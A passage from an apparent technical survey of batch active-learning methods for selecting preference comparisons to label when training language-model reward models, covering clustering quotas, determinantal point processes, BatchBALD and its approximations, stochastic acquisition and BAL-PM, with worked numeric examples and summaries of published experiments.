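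BADGE doesn't need most of the settings that the other methods do. For those methods, the right shortlist length depends on the batch size. At Biyik and colleagues' ratio of twenty shortlisted comparisons for each place in the batch, a batch of 5,000 needs a shortlist of 100,000. That is the entire pool in the earlier contract example, so the uncertainty scores would exclude nothing. A shortlist of 10,000 keeps the most uncertain tenth, but if that tenth covers only a few kinds of question, no clustering method can make the batch varied. A developer can check for this by grouping the shortlist using the cut-off distance from the hand test. If there are far fewer groups than places in the batch, the shortlist is too short.

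Another option is to cluster the whole pool first and make a separate shortlist in each cluster. *OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing training examples that combine images and text, gives each cluster a quota, shortlists roughly twice that many of the examples on which the model is least confident, and picks a varied subset of them. This ensures that every sizeable cluster is represented, but some labels go to clusters the model already handles well.

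Choosing the number of clusters involves a similar trade-off. With one label per cluster, a batch of 5,000 needs 5,000 clusters. If the shortlist contains only 1,000 distinct questions, the algorithm has to put near copies of the same question in different clusters, and the batch gets about five of each. With too few clusters, different questions share a cluster and some receive no label. The elbow method often fails to identify the right number because its curve bends too gradually.

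When there are fewer clusters than labels, the developer must also decide how many labels each cluster gets. *OnceSelect* sets quotas in proportion to cluster size, while DUO takes one pair from each cluster. The better rule depends on what the developer wants the reward model to get right.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 comparisons has one cluster of 910 and nine clusters of 10. The comparisons in each cluster all test the same yes-or-no question about annotators' preferences. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each label gives the right answer with probability 0.8. The developer can afford ten labels and accepts the majority answer in each cluster. Any labels not used on the large cluster go to the small ones, one each.

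| Labels for the large cluster | Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | Share of the pool answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 88% |
| 9 (proportional) | 5.8 | 94% |

Proportional quotas give the best accuracy on the pool but leave answers for eight of the small clusters no better than chance. Equal quotas produce correct answers to the most questions but get the most common one wrong a fifth of the time. Giving the large cluster three labels is a reasonable compromise. Compared with equal quotas, it gets half a question fewer right on average but raises pool accuracy by eight percentage points. The three labels should go to different members of the cluster, which also tests whether its comparisons involve the same question.

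Cluster size is a good guide to how many labels a cluster needs only if the pool resembles the responses that the reward model will score. A cluster may be large only because the developer generated more responses to its prompts. Counting distinct prompts instead of comparisons removes that effect. A rare topic with serious consequences, such as medical advice, may deserve extra labels even if its cluster is small.

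## Choosing with determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns every possible batch a number that rises with the scores of its comparisons and falls when they resemble one another. This number combines uncertainty and similarity, which most clustering methods handle in separate steps. Physicists introduced DPPs to describe fermions, particles that cannot share the same state. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) brought them to a wider audience with applications such as finding varied search results.

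### From scores and similarities to a determinant

A DPP starts from a kernel matrix L, which has one row and one column for each comparison in the pool. The probability of drawing a set A is

P(A) ∝ det(L_A)

where L_A keeps only the rows and columns that belong to A. For two comparisons i and j, the determinant is L_ii L_jj − L_ij², so it shrinks as the entry linking them grows. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) separates the kernel into quality and similarity:

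L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j

Here q_i is a nonnegative score, such as BALD, and S_ij is the similarity between comparisons i and j, with S_ii = 1. S must be positive semidefinite so that no set gets a negative probability. The determinant for a set then has two factors, the product of the squared scores and the determinant of the set's similarity matrix.

Suppose two comparisons each have a score of 1 and are near copies, with a similarity of 0.95. A third comparison has a score of only 0.8, but its similarity to the first is 0.1.

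| Batch of two | Product of squared scores | Determinant of similarities | Determinant of L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison and its near copy | 1 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| First comparison and the different one | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.634 |

The second batch is 6.5 times as likely as the first. Doubling every score would multiply both determinants by 16 and leave that ratio unchanged, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter when comparing batches of the same size.

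*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) explains that the determinant is also a squared volume. Each comparison is represented by an arrow whose length is its score, and the similarity of two comparisons is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two arrows span a parallelogram, and the determinant is its squared area. For the near copies, the angle is 18 degrees and the area is 0.31, which squares to 0.0975. For the other pair, the angle is 84 degrees and the area is 0.80, which squares to 0.634. Three arrows span a three-dimensional solid, and so on.

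If a batch contains the same comparison twice, two of its arrows point the same way and the volume is zero, whatever the scores. A DPP with this kernel therefore never selects an exact repeat. This is too strict when labels are noisy, because labeling the same comparison again can then be useful.

### Sampling a batch or seeking the most probable one

An ordinary DPP can return a set of any size. The probability of each set is its determinant divided by det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix, because the determinants of all possible sets add up to det(L + I). If the near copy's similarity to the different comparison is also 0.1, this total is 5.07 for the three comparisons. The DPP would return exactly two comparisons only 27% of the time, and an empty batch 20% of the time. A developer who has booked annotators needs a fixed number of comparisons, so practical methods use a k-DPP, which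 applies the same rule only to sets of size k. With k set to 2, each batch containing the different comparison has a 46% chance of being chosen, and the batch of near copies has a 7% chance.

A developer can draw a batch at random from this distribution or look for its mode, the most probable batch. Exact sampling is slow because it requires the eigenvectors of the whole kernel. Bıyık and Anari's team instead approximated it by starting from a good batch and repeatedly replacing one item at a time. They compared this method with an approximate mode on 1,000 artificial points in two classes. Over 100 runs, the resulting classifiers had similar accuracy, but the mode took less time, so the team used it in their later experiments.

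Finding the exact mode is NP-hard. *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) notes that for a fixed batch size k, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a determinant within a factor of 2^(ck) of the largest, for some constant c > 0, unless P = NP. This factor grows exponentially with k.

### Sequential greedy selection

In practice, developers approximate the mode by adding one comparison at a time. Adding comparison j multiplies the determinant by

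q_j² × (1 − the share of j's arrow that the batch already covers)

The share is the squared length of the part of the arrow that lies along the arrows already in the batch, divided by the squared length of the whole arrow. When the batch contains only comparison i, the share for comparison j is S_ij².

On the five comparisons from the successive-elimination example, with a Gaussian similarity of width σ = 1.5, the method first chooses P, which has the highest BALD score, 0.53 bits. The factors for the others are then 0.026 for P's near copy Q, 0.087 for R, 0.164 for S and 0.104 for T. The method chooses S next, so the batch is P and S, as with successive elimination.

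The same calculation can account for comparisons that are still with annotators. A developer starts from the pending batch instead of an empty one, so any candidate close to a pending comparison gets a small factor. Bıyık and colleagues did this in 2019 with every item they had already selected, even those already labelled. For a reward model, including labelled comparisons may penalise similarity twice, because retraining on their labels usually lowers the scores of similar comparisons.

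The guarantee for this procedure is weak. The determinant of the batch it selects is within a factor of k^O(k) of the best, where the exponent grows in proportion to k. The 63% guarantee from submodularity doesn't apply because the logarithm of the determinant, though submodular, can fall when the batch grows. In the first example, adding the different comparison lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.634. Adding the identity matrix to L_A before taking the determinant restores the 63% guarantee for the new measure, but also changes which batches score well.

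Bıyık and Anari's team also devised an algorithm with a better guarantee. It first solves an easier problem in which a batch may contain fractions of comparisons, then adds the comparison with the largest fraction to the batch and repeats. The resulting determinant is within a factor of e^k of the largest possible, where k is the batch size. For a batch of ten, that factor is about 22,000, but the determinant is a product of ten factors, so the loss averages at most a factor of about 2.7 per comparison. In tests on 100 random sets of 200 points for each batch size, the algorithm equalled or beat sequential greedy selection in 93% of batches of three and 97% of batches of 20. The team still used greedy selection in its main experiments because it is much faster.

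### Trading score against diversity

Two exponents adjust the balance:

P(A) ∝ (product of q_i^(2γ)) × det(S_A)^α

Raising γ gives more weight to the scores, and raising α gives more weight to diversity. In the first example, they change how much more likely the varied batch is than the batch of near copies:

| γ | α | Probability of the varied batch, relative to the near copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.2 times |
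| 1 | 1 | 6.5 times |
| 1 | 2 | 66 times |
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 times |

At γ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at γ = 6 the method selects the near copies again. Only the ratio of the exponents affects the mode, the most probable batch, so a developer can fix α at 1 and tune γ. Both exponents matter for random sampling, and the exact sampling methods for ordinary DPPs no longer apply when α differs from 1.

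Tuning γ on real annotators would use up the labels that the method is supposed to save. For robot tasks, Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, tuned it on simulated users instead. He generated 100 random reward functions per task, simulated a user for each and kept the γ that led to the fastest learning. This was 1 for two tasks, 4 for a third and 0 for a driving task, but the choice made little difference. One likely reason is that the shortlist had already removed nearly all the candidates, so those that remained had similar scores. A language-model developer who shortlists a tenth of the pool would have a wider range of scores, and γ could matter more.

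### The robot experiments

Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper introduced the clustering methods and successive elimination. The 2019 paper added the DPP and tested it on four simulated tasks, each with 100,000 candidate comparisons. The paper scored each comparison by how many possible reward weights an answer was expected to rule out. The DPP beat the four earlier methods on every task (p < 0.05), except that it tied with successive elimination on a simple artificial system.

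The larger test came in 2024, when Biyik and colleagues changed the score to mutual information, which is BALD. They used five tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. The true reward in each was a weighted sum of between three and six features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The experiment had the following steps:

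1. Generate 500,000 candidate comparisons for each task from random movements.
2. Draw 100 random sets of true weights and simulate a user for each, who always prefers the option with the higher reward.
3. Shortlist the 200 comparisons with the highest scores, select a batch of 10, collect the answers and update the estimated weights.
4. Repeat for six batches, or nine for the lunar lander, which has the most features.

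They measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights after each batch, and compared methods by the area under the resulting curve. One of the six methods, simulated annealing, made random changes to search for the batch with the most joint information. They gave it only as much time as the slowest of the other methods took, so its result doesn't show what a longer search could achieve.

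| Rank | Method | Compared with the methods below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | Better on four tasks (p < 0.005), but behind successive elimination on Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Better on all tasks, mostly at p < 0.005, except for a tie with simulated annealing on the driving task |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Better than medoids and top-k on all tasks (p < 0.005). Better than boundary medoids on four (p < 0.05 or lower) and worse on the swimmer (p < 0.05) |
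| 4 | Boundary medoids | Better on all tasks (p < 0.005) |
| 5 | Medoids | Better on four tasks (p < 0.005), with a tie on Lunar Lander |
| 6 | Top-k selection | |

The p-values show that the ordering is consistent across simulated users, but they don't measure the size of the gaps. Lunar Lander, the exception, had six features, making it the task with the most dimensions. That exception may matter for language models, whose embeddings have thousands of dimensions, although a single task can't establish that the number of dimensions was the cause.

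The simulated users made no mistakes, which favours diversity, because asking them the same question again, which a DPP avoids, would have added no information. Human annotators are less consistent, so repeating a question could be useful with them.

All the batch methods took between 2.85 and 3.70 seconds per comparison, while choosing one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. That gap exaggerates the benefit of batching, because the one-at-a-time method designed new robot movements for each comparison instead of picking from the 500,000. In the thesis, Bıyık reports that the DPP took 5.5 to 10.8 seconds per comparison and the simpler methods took 3.8 to 5.7. He suggests the simpler methods when speed matters, and warns that the difference in speed could grow with larger batches.

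The thesis also gives a weak performance guarantee for the DPP. With batches of ten and about 30 times as many comparisons, the DPP is guaranteed to rule out at least 95% of the volume of possible weights that the best one-at-a-time strategy would. The proof assumes that only the highest-scoring comparison in each batch is useful. Top-k selection has the same guarantee, so the guarantee is not evidence that diversity helps.

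In a user study, ten people each answered 150 comparisons for the driving task and 150 for the tossing task, all chosen by successive elimination rather than the DPP. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 were enough to learn which basket a person preferred. The study had no group with randomly chosen comparisons, so it shows that batches can work with real people but not that diverse selection reduces the number of labels needed. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) is a software library that includes the DPP and the simpler methods, which would make it easier to test diverse selection against random selection for robots.

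### Why a linear kernel runs out of dimensions

To use a DPP on language-model comparisons, a developer has to choose a similarity measure. The simplest is the inner product of two comparisons' difference vectors, each scaled to length 1. The order of the responses within a comparison then doesn't matter, because swapping them reverses the difference vector and leaves the volume unchanged.

However, a linear kernel limits the batch size. *RD-DPP* (2023), which presents a method for selecting training data, states that k can't exceed the rank of L. For inner products, the rank is at most the number of dimensions in the embedding. LLaMA 7B embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so every batch of 5,000 has a determinant of zero, and sequential greedy selection has no basis for its last 904 choices. If it starts from 5,000 pending comparisons, it may have no basis for any of its choices. Real embeddings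 behave as if they had fewer dimensions, so the determinant's factors would become too small to be meaningful well before the formal limit.

The robot experiments used a Gaussian kernel. A linear kernel would also have failed here, giving every batch a determinant of zero, because the batches of ten were larger than the number of features in every task.

This limit can also affect small batches. The difference vectors for the three comparisons between three responses to one prompt lie in a plane, so a linear DPP never selects all three for the same batch. The third comparison adds no new direction for a linear reward model, but its label can still correct an error in the first two labels.

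Three changes avoid the problem:

- Squaring the inner product, which was one of the remedies for the order problem, raises the maximum rank from D to D(D + 1)/2, where D is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 8.4 million.
- A Gaussian kernel has full rank as long as no two difference vectors are identical.
- Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to L_A keeps every determinant above zero, even for exact copies.

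The last change also weakens the penalty for similarity. In the first example, adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry reduces the varied batch's advantage from 6.5 times to 2.6 times, and adding 1 reduces it to 1.06 times. Some weakening is reasonable with noisy labels, but the developer has to decide how much.

### Choosing the width of a Gaussian kernel

The width σ determines how close two comparisons must be to count as similar. Adding a sixth comparison to the greedy example shows what goes wrong when it is too small or too large. U is the one with a page of broken formatting, at (9, 9), and here it has a BALD score of 0.20 bits. After choosing P, sequential greedy selection takes the comparison with the largest factor:

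| Width σ | Q | R | S | T | U | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.234 | 0.090 | 0.168 | 0.221 | 0.040 | Q, the near copy |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.040 | T, just ahead of S |
| 1.5 | 0.026 | 0.087 | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.040 | S |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.029 | U, the broken response |

At 0.3, nearly all the similarities between different comparisons are close to zero, so the determinant depends almost entirely on the scores and the DPP reproduces top-k selection. At 10, all the comparisons except U have similarities to P above 0.95. Their factors are so small that distance outweighs the score, and the DPP selects U, an outlier with little information. In large batches, the determinants can also become too small for a computer to calculate accurately. Between these extremes, U's low score keeps it out of the batch, which is an advantage over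 the farthest-point algorithm.

Biyik and colleagues set the width to the expected distance between the two closest of k random points in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. The rule suits a few features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but not text embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, two random points in such a cube are about 26 apart, and even the closest pair among thousands is about 25 apart. Difference vectors scaled to length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so with a width of 25, every similarity would exceed 0.99.

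A better starting point for the width is the distance at which duplicates become rare, which the developer can find from the hand check of nearest neighbours. If that distance is 0.4, a near copy at 0.2 from a selected comparison keeps 22% of its squared score, a comparison at 0.4 keeps 63%, and one at a typical distance of 1.4 keeps almost all of it. The DPP then mostly filters out near copies and ranks the rest by score. That suits high-dimensional embeddings, where large distances carry little information. The developer should also sum the Gaussian over both signs of the difference vector, so that swapped copies count as similar.

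### Determinants in language-model research

Few, if any, published papers appear to use DPPs to choose language-model comparisons. The closest work uses the determinant of a different matrix, the Fisher information, which has one row per reward-model parameter instead of one per comparison. Shen and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix to it to prevent a determinant of zero. Zhao and Jun test sequential greedy selection by such a determinant, among other methods, with a frozen language model and a linear last layer.

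Like the DPP, these methods favor arrows that point in different directions, but they are closer to a linear kernel than to the Gaussian one used in the robot experiments. Their results therefore can't show whether a Gaussian DPP would work on text. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully studied how well the approximations behind optimal design hold for deep reward models. On present evidence, successive elimination is a sensible alternative to the DPP for a first trial on text. It came second in the robot experiments, did best on the task with the most features, and doesn't require choosing a kernel width or an exponent.

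## Choosing by the information a whole batch carries

A DPP combines each comparison's score with a separate measure of similarity, which the developer has to design and tune. BatchBALD, which Kirsch and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the reward model's predictions. It scores a batch by how much its labels together should reveal about the model's parameters. Two comparisons are redundant on this measure if the answer to one makes the answer to the other easier to predict.

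### The score for a whole batch

For labels y₁ to y_b, the score is the mutual information between the labels and the parameters θ:

I(y₁, …, y_b; θ) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ (average over θ of H(yᵢ given θ))

The first term is the joint entropy of the labels, and the second is their noise. For a single label, the whole expression is the BALD score.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, which give these probabilities that an annotator will prefer the first response:

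| Comparison | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note of caution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Near copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bulleted list | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each comparison has a BALD score of 0.531 bits. Two labels can come out in four ways, and a member's probability for each outcome is the product of its probabilities for the two labels. Averaging over the members gives:

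| | Caution and near copy | Caution and list |
|---|---|---|
| First response wins both | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| First response wins only the first comparison | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| First response wins only the second comparison | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| First response wins neither | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Entropy of the outcomes | 1.680 bits | 2.000 bits |
| Noise in the two labels | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits |
| Information about the parameters | 0.742 bits | 1.062 bits |

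The near copy adds only 0.211 bits, the same as the repeated label in the earlier two-hypothesis example, while the list comparison adds 0.531. The single BALD scores sum to 1.062 bits for both batches. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) prove in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* that this sum exceeds the joint score by Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁, …, y_b), called the total correlation. The total correlation is 0.320 bits for the near copies and zero for the other pair, whose labels are independent.

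Swapping the responses in the near copy would turn its 0.9s into 0.1s and vice versa. This only renames the outcomes, so BatchBALD doesn't have the order problem that affects difference vectors. However, it treats two unrelated comparisons as copies if the members happen to divide in the same way on both. Four members can divide into two camps in only seven ways, and ten members in 511.

### BatchBALD for preference labels

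BatchBALD builds the batch by sequential greedy selection. It keeps a table with one column for each of the K ensemble members and one row for each way the labels chosen so far could come out:

1. Compute every member's prediction for every comparison in the pool. Start the table with a single row of ones.
2. For each candidate, multiply every row by the members' probabilities that the first response wins, then average across the row. Do the same with the probabilities that the second response wins. The results are the probabilities of all the joint outcomes with that candidate included.
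3. Compute the entropy of these outcomes and subtract the noise of the candidate and the comparisons already chosen.
4. Add the candidate with the highest result to the batch. Replace each row of the table with two, one for each possible label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch is full.

The predictions don't change within a round, so the developer runs the reward models on the pool only once. Each column of the table must hold the same member's predictions for every comparison. This is automatic with an ensemble, but Kirsch and colleagues used dropout, which produces varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. They had to apply the same set of random patterns to every image so that the table captured dependencies between labels.

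The table of joint outcomes doubles in size with each comparison added to the batch. Ten comparisons have 1,024 joint outcomes, 20 have about a million and 320 have about 2 × 10⁹⁶. For larger batches, Kirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the full table with 10,000 sampled outcomes. Their images each had ten possible digits, and exact calculation was faster for only about the first four images. Preference labels have two values, so the full table stays below 10,000 rows for batches of up to 13 comparisons. To sample a joint outcome for preference labels, a developer can pick an ensemble member at random and simulate a label for each chosen comparison from that member's probabilities.

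The published running time, for c possible labels, m sampled outcomes and a pool of N items, is

O(b · c · min(cᵇ, m) · N · K)

Scoring every possible batch would take O(cᵇ · Nᵇ · K), while top-k selection by BALD takes O((b + K) · N). With ten ensemble members and a pool of 100,000 comparisons, the formula for greedy BatchBALD gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for a batch of ten. For a batch of 5,000 with 10,000 sampled outcomes, it gives 10¹⁴, nearly 5,000 times as many.

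One experiment in *BatchBALD* resembles training a reward model built on a pretrained language model. Kirsch and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on another dataset and fine-tuned it on batches of ten images. BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy, while top-k selection needed 1,330. This 12% saving is much smaller than the saving on the artificially duplicated digits, and image labels contain far less noise than preferences.

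### An ensemble runs out of information

For a reward-model ensemble, BatchBALD has a limit that matters more than its running time. An ensemble of K members represents θ as K equally likely possibilities, which have an entropy of log₂ K bits. Labels cannot reveal more about θ than there is to know, so

I(y₁, …, y_b; θ) ≤ log₂ K

That is 2 bits for four members and 3.3 bits for ten, however large the batch.

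Suppose an ensemble has eight members, one for each combination of views on three yes-or-no questions about annotators' preferences. Every comparison tests one of the questions, and each member gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.9. BatchBALD asks about each question once, then goes through them again:

| Choices | Information added by each | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.531 bits | 1.59 bits |
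| 4 to 6 | 0.211 bits | 2.23 bits |
| 7 to 9 | 0.120 bits | 2.59 bits |
| 10 to 12 | 0.060 bits | 2.77 bits |

The limit is 3 bits, so all later choices together can add at most 0.23 bits. Comparisons about other topics wouldn't raise the limit, because eight members cannot differ independently on more than three yes-or-no questions.

With noisier labels, a batch approaches the limit more slowly. If the members' probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, no comparison could add more than 0.278 bits, and ten members would supply at least 12 useful choices. But a batch of 320 could average only about 0.01 bits per comparison. Once the scores flatten, the remaining differences between candidates may be smaller than the error from sampling outcomes, and the choice becomes close to random. Pending comparisons make this worse. If a developer includes 5,000 of them in the calculation, as a weekly contract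 would require, they may account for nearly all the available information before the developer chooses any new comparisons.

The ensemble sets this limit, since labels can provide far more than 3.3 bits of information about a model with thousands of weights. Raising the limit with a larger ensemble takes a lot of computation because each extra bit requires twice as many members. For 50 comparisons to add 0.278 bits each, an ensemble would need about 15,000 members. Dropout produces extra predictions with less computation, but 100 of them raise the limit only to 6.6 bits. A continuous distribution over the last layer's weights has no such limit, and for a Gaussian distribution the calculation leads to D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues relate to BALD.

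Small batches can work despite the limit. In the experiments with duplicated digits, BatchBALD chose ten images at a time using only ten dropout predictions and still handled the duplicates.

### When information about parameters misleads

More information about the parameters doesn't always mean better predictions. *Information Condensing Active Learning* (Jain, Liu and Gifford, 2020) shows this with an example that also works with two-way labels. Suppose ten models are equally likely and labels have no noise. On one rare comparison, five models predict each answer, so its label gives 1 bit of information about which model is correct. All the other comparisons in the pool depend on a single question, on which nine models give the same answer and one gives the other, so labeling any of them gives 0.47 bits. BatchBALD chooses the rare comparison first, which lowers the uncertainty about the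 common question only from 0.47 to 0.36 bits on average. Any of the other comparisons would have lowered it to zero.

Jain and colleagues instead choose the batch whose predicted labels depend most strongly on the predictions for the rest of the pool. On handwritten characters, this reduced the average uncertainty of the model's predictions more than BatchBALD did. Their method also makes the pool's composition matter more, because a topic with many near copies gets more weight.

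Another problem arises when an ensemble contains few accurate models. In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) found that networks sampled for digit images clustered around mediocre solutions, with few near the more accurate ones. The most informative labels then mainly distinguish mediocre networks from each other. Zhang and colleagues reduce this waste by counting only pairs of networks whose predictions differ on enough of the pool. Reward-model ensembles that share a starting model may need a similar rule, though it can't add a good model to an ensemble that lacks one.

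*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports a simple case in which BatchBALD chooses the same point twice. The paper attributes this to BatchBALD confusing epistemic uncertainty with label noise, but when labels are noisy, choosing a point twice isn't necessarily a mistake. The paper's alternative scores the model's predicted probabilities instead of the noisy labels, and it chooses two different points in the same case.

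### Large BatchBALD

Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid the table of outcomes by estimating the overlap between labels one pair at a time. Their Large BatchBALD takes the sum of the single BALD scores and subtracts the mutual information between each pair of labels:

Score = Σ BALDᵢ − Σ over pairs of I(yᵢ; yⱼ)

Their printed formula sums over i and j separately, so it would subtract every overlap twice. Subtracting each overlap once gives the exact value for a batch of two. Kirsch independently developed a similar approximation.

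Large BatchBALD approximates BatchBALD in much less time. It took 20 seconds to choose 20 digit images from a pool of about 50,000, while BatchBALD took 839 seconds. On 120,000 news texts, with batches of ten, Large BatchBALD produced a better topic classifier than BALD or BatchBALD. On duplicated digit images, it did slightly worse than random selection at first but overtook it after a few hundred labels.

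Ignoring overlaps among three or more labels becomes a problem when a batch contains several similar comparisons. For copies of the comparison about notes of caution, the two scores are:

| Copies in the batch | Exact information | Large BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.742 bits | 0.742 bits |
| 3 | 0.862 bits | 0.633 bits |
| 4 | 0.922 bits | 0.204 bits |
| 5 | 0.957 bits | −0.544 bits |

Adding a label never reduces the true information in a batch, but it can reduce Large BatchBALD's estimate of it. In the eight-member example, this error could distort sequential greedy selection. After six choices, two for each question, a third comparison about any of the questions would add 0.120 bits, but the approximation scores it at −0.109. A comparison on which all eight members agree has a BALD score of zero and no overlaps, so it scores zero and is chosen instead. Large BatchBALD may therefore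 start choosing comparisons from which the ensemble can learn nothing. A developer can stop using it when the best score reaches zero and fill the remaining places by another method.

### Adding chance to single scores

A cheaper approach keeps the single BALD scores but doesn't always take the highest. In their 2021 work on stochastic batches, Kirsch and colleagues treat today's scores as rough guesses at what the scores will be once other labels arrive. They propose three ways to turn scores into chances of selection, where s is a comparison's BALD score, r is its rank and β controls the amount of randomness:

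| Method | Chance of selection proportional to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SoftmaxBALD | e^(βs) | Depends on differences between scores |
| PowerBALD | s^β | Never selects a comparison with a score of zero |
| SoftRankBALD | r^(−β) | Uses only the order of the scores |

At β = 0 the choice is random, though PowerBALD still needs a rule for scores of zero. As β grows, all three methods approach top-k selection. A developer can select the whole batch at once by adding independent Gumbel noise with scale 1/β to each s, ln s or −ln r and taking the k highest results, which is equivalent to drawing comparisons one by one without replacement.

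The amount of randomness determines how well this works. Suppose a pool has ten copies of one comparison, each with a score of 0.5, and 990 other comparisons with a score of 0.25:

| Method | Chance that the first choice is one of the copies |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 1% |
| SoftmaxBALD, β = 1 | 1.3% |
| PowerBALD, β = 1 | 2% |
| SoftRankBALD, β = 1 | 39% |
| PowerBALD, β = 8 | 72% |
| Top-k selection | 100% |

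With β = 1, PowerBALD avoids filling the batch with copies, but mostly because it makes little use of the scores. None of the three methods checks whether two comparisons are similar, so choosing one copy doesn't make them less likely to choose another.

Even so, these methods did well on images. On digits with added duplicates, all three clearly beat top-k selection and came close to BatchBALD. On a dataset of 500,000 traffic-camera images with natural duplicates, PowerBALD matched BADGE with batches of 100. Choosing 500 items from a pool of 10,000 took BatchBALD more than eight hours, compared with 0.2 seconds for the random methods. The published version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), examines when the slower batch methods are worth the extra computation.

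Rubashevskii and colleagues also added randomness to Large BatchBALD by raising its scores to a power in the same way. This combination gave the best results on the news texts and on several image datasets.

### BAL-PM: uncertainty plus varied prompts

Melo and colleagues designed their method, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), for language-model comparisons. It leaves the BALD scores alone and adds a reward for prompts unlike those already selected:

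Score = BALD + β × (entropy of the selected prompts, including this one)

Here β is the weight on diversity. The entropy is high when the prompts' embeddings are spread widely and low when they crowd together. Nearest-neighbour estimators measure crowding by how far one has to go from a point to find a given number of others. If only the selected prompts count as neighbours, this works badly at first, because the nearest ones may be in a distant part of the embedding space. Melo and colleagues therefore use the whole pool to set a radius around each prompt, then count the selected comparisons whose prompts fall inside it. For prompt x, the part of the entropy that affects the choice is

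e(x) = ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, and n(x) is the number of selected comparisons whose prompts lie within D(x)/2 of x. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. In theory d is the embedding's number of dimensions, but Melo and colleagues tuned it and chose 1.

With d = 1, the first selected neighbour lowers e(x) by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. With d = 4,096, the first would lower it by only 1/4,096, so repeated prompts would carry almost no penalty.

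Each round has these steps:

1. Train an ensemble of small networks on the labels so far, using stored embeddings from a frozen language model, and calculate every comparison's BALD score.
2. Count the selected neighbours of each prompt.
3. Add the comparison with the highest value of BALD + β × e(x) to the batch.
4. Add 1 to the count of every remaining comparison whose radius includes the new prompt. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.

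Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01. Suppose two comparisons with the same prompt have BALD scores of 0.030 and 0.028, an unrelated one has 0.022, and all three start with the same e(x). The method picks the first, which lowers the second's total score by 0.010, so it picks the unrelated comparison next. Updating the counts keeps the method from picking the same prompt twice in a row here, and it requires no retraining.

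Pools with many pairs per prompt need an adjustment. If a pool contains all 45 pairs from ten responses to each prompt, every prompt has 44 exact copies, so the distance to the 13th neighbour is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A developer can avoid this by measuring D(x) among distinct prompts.

### What BAL-PM saved

The main experiment simulated active learning on the 92,858 Reddit comparisons, which share about 14,000 prompts and already had human labels. The method started with 320 labels and selected batches of 320 for 75 rounds, or 24,000 labels in all. Melo and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds and measured the average log-likelihood of the annotators' choices, which depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are as well as on whether the model predicts the right winner.

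| Test data | Saving in labels over random selection | Top-k selection by BALD |
|---|---|---|
| 50,719 Reddit comparisons | 33% | No better than random |
| 2,284 comparisons of news summaries | 68% | Better than random, but behind BAL-PM |

The reward models in the second row were also trained only on Reddit labels, so that test measures how well they transfer to other material. With the larger language models, the saving on Reddit was 31% to 33%. After 24,000 labels, BAL-PM performed about as well as a model trained on the full set.

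The makeup of BALD's batches supports redundancy as an explanation for its failure. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some prompts more than ten times. A random batch of 320 would contain only about four pairs of matching prompts if all 14,000 prompts were equally common.

BAL-PM also beat PowerBALD, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD on both test sets, so on this data a direct penalty for similar prompts worked better than randomness. The tuned settings suggest that the ensemble's BALD scores varied little. SoftmaxBALD did best with β = 10,000, the highest value tried. At that setting, a score difference of 0.0001 makes the higher-scoring comparison 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other. A diversity weight of 0.01 also makes sense only if score differences are typically small. An ensemble that disagreed more would probably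 need a larger weight.

Melo and colleagues found that the method needs both terms of its score. They also tried replacing parts of it:

- Replacing BALD with the entropy of the average prediction, which includes label noise, made the results much worse.
- Setting the radius from the whole pool saved about 20% of the labels on Reddit compared with using only the selected prompts. It made no difference on the news summaries.

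### Limits and later work

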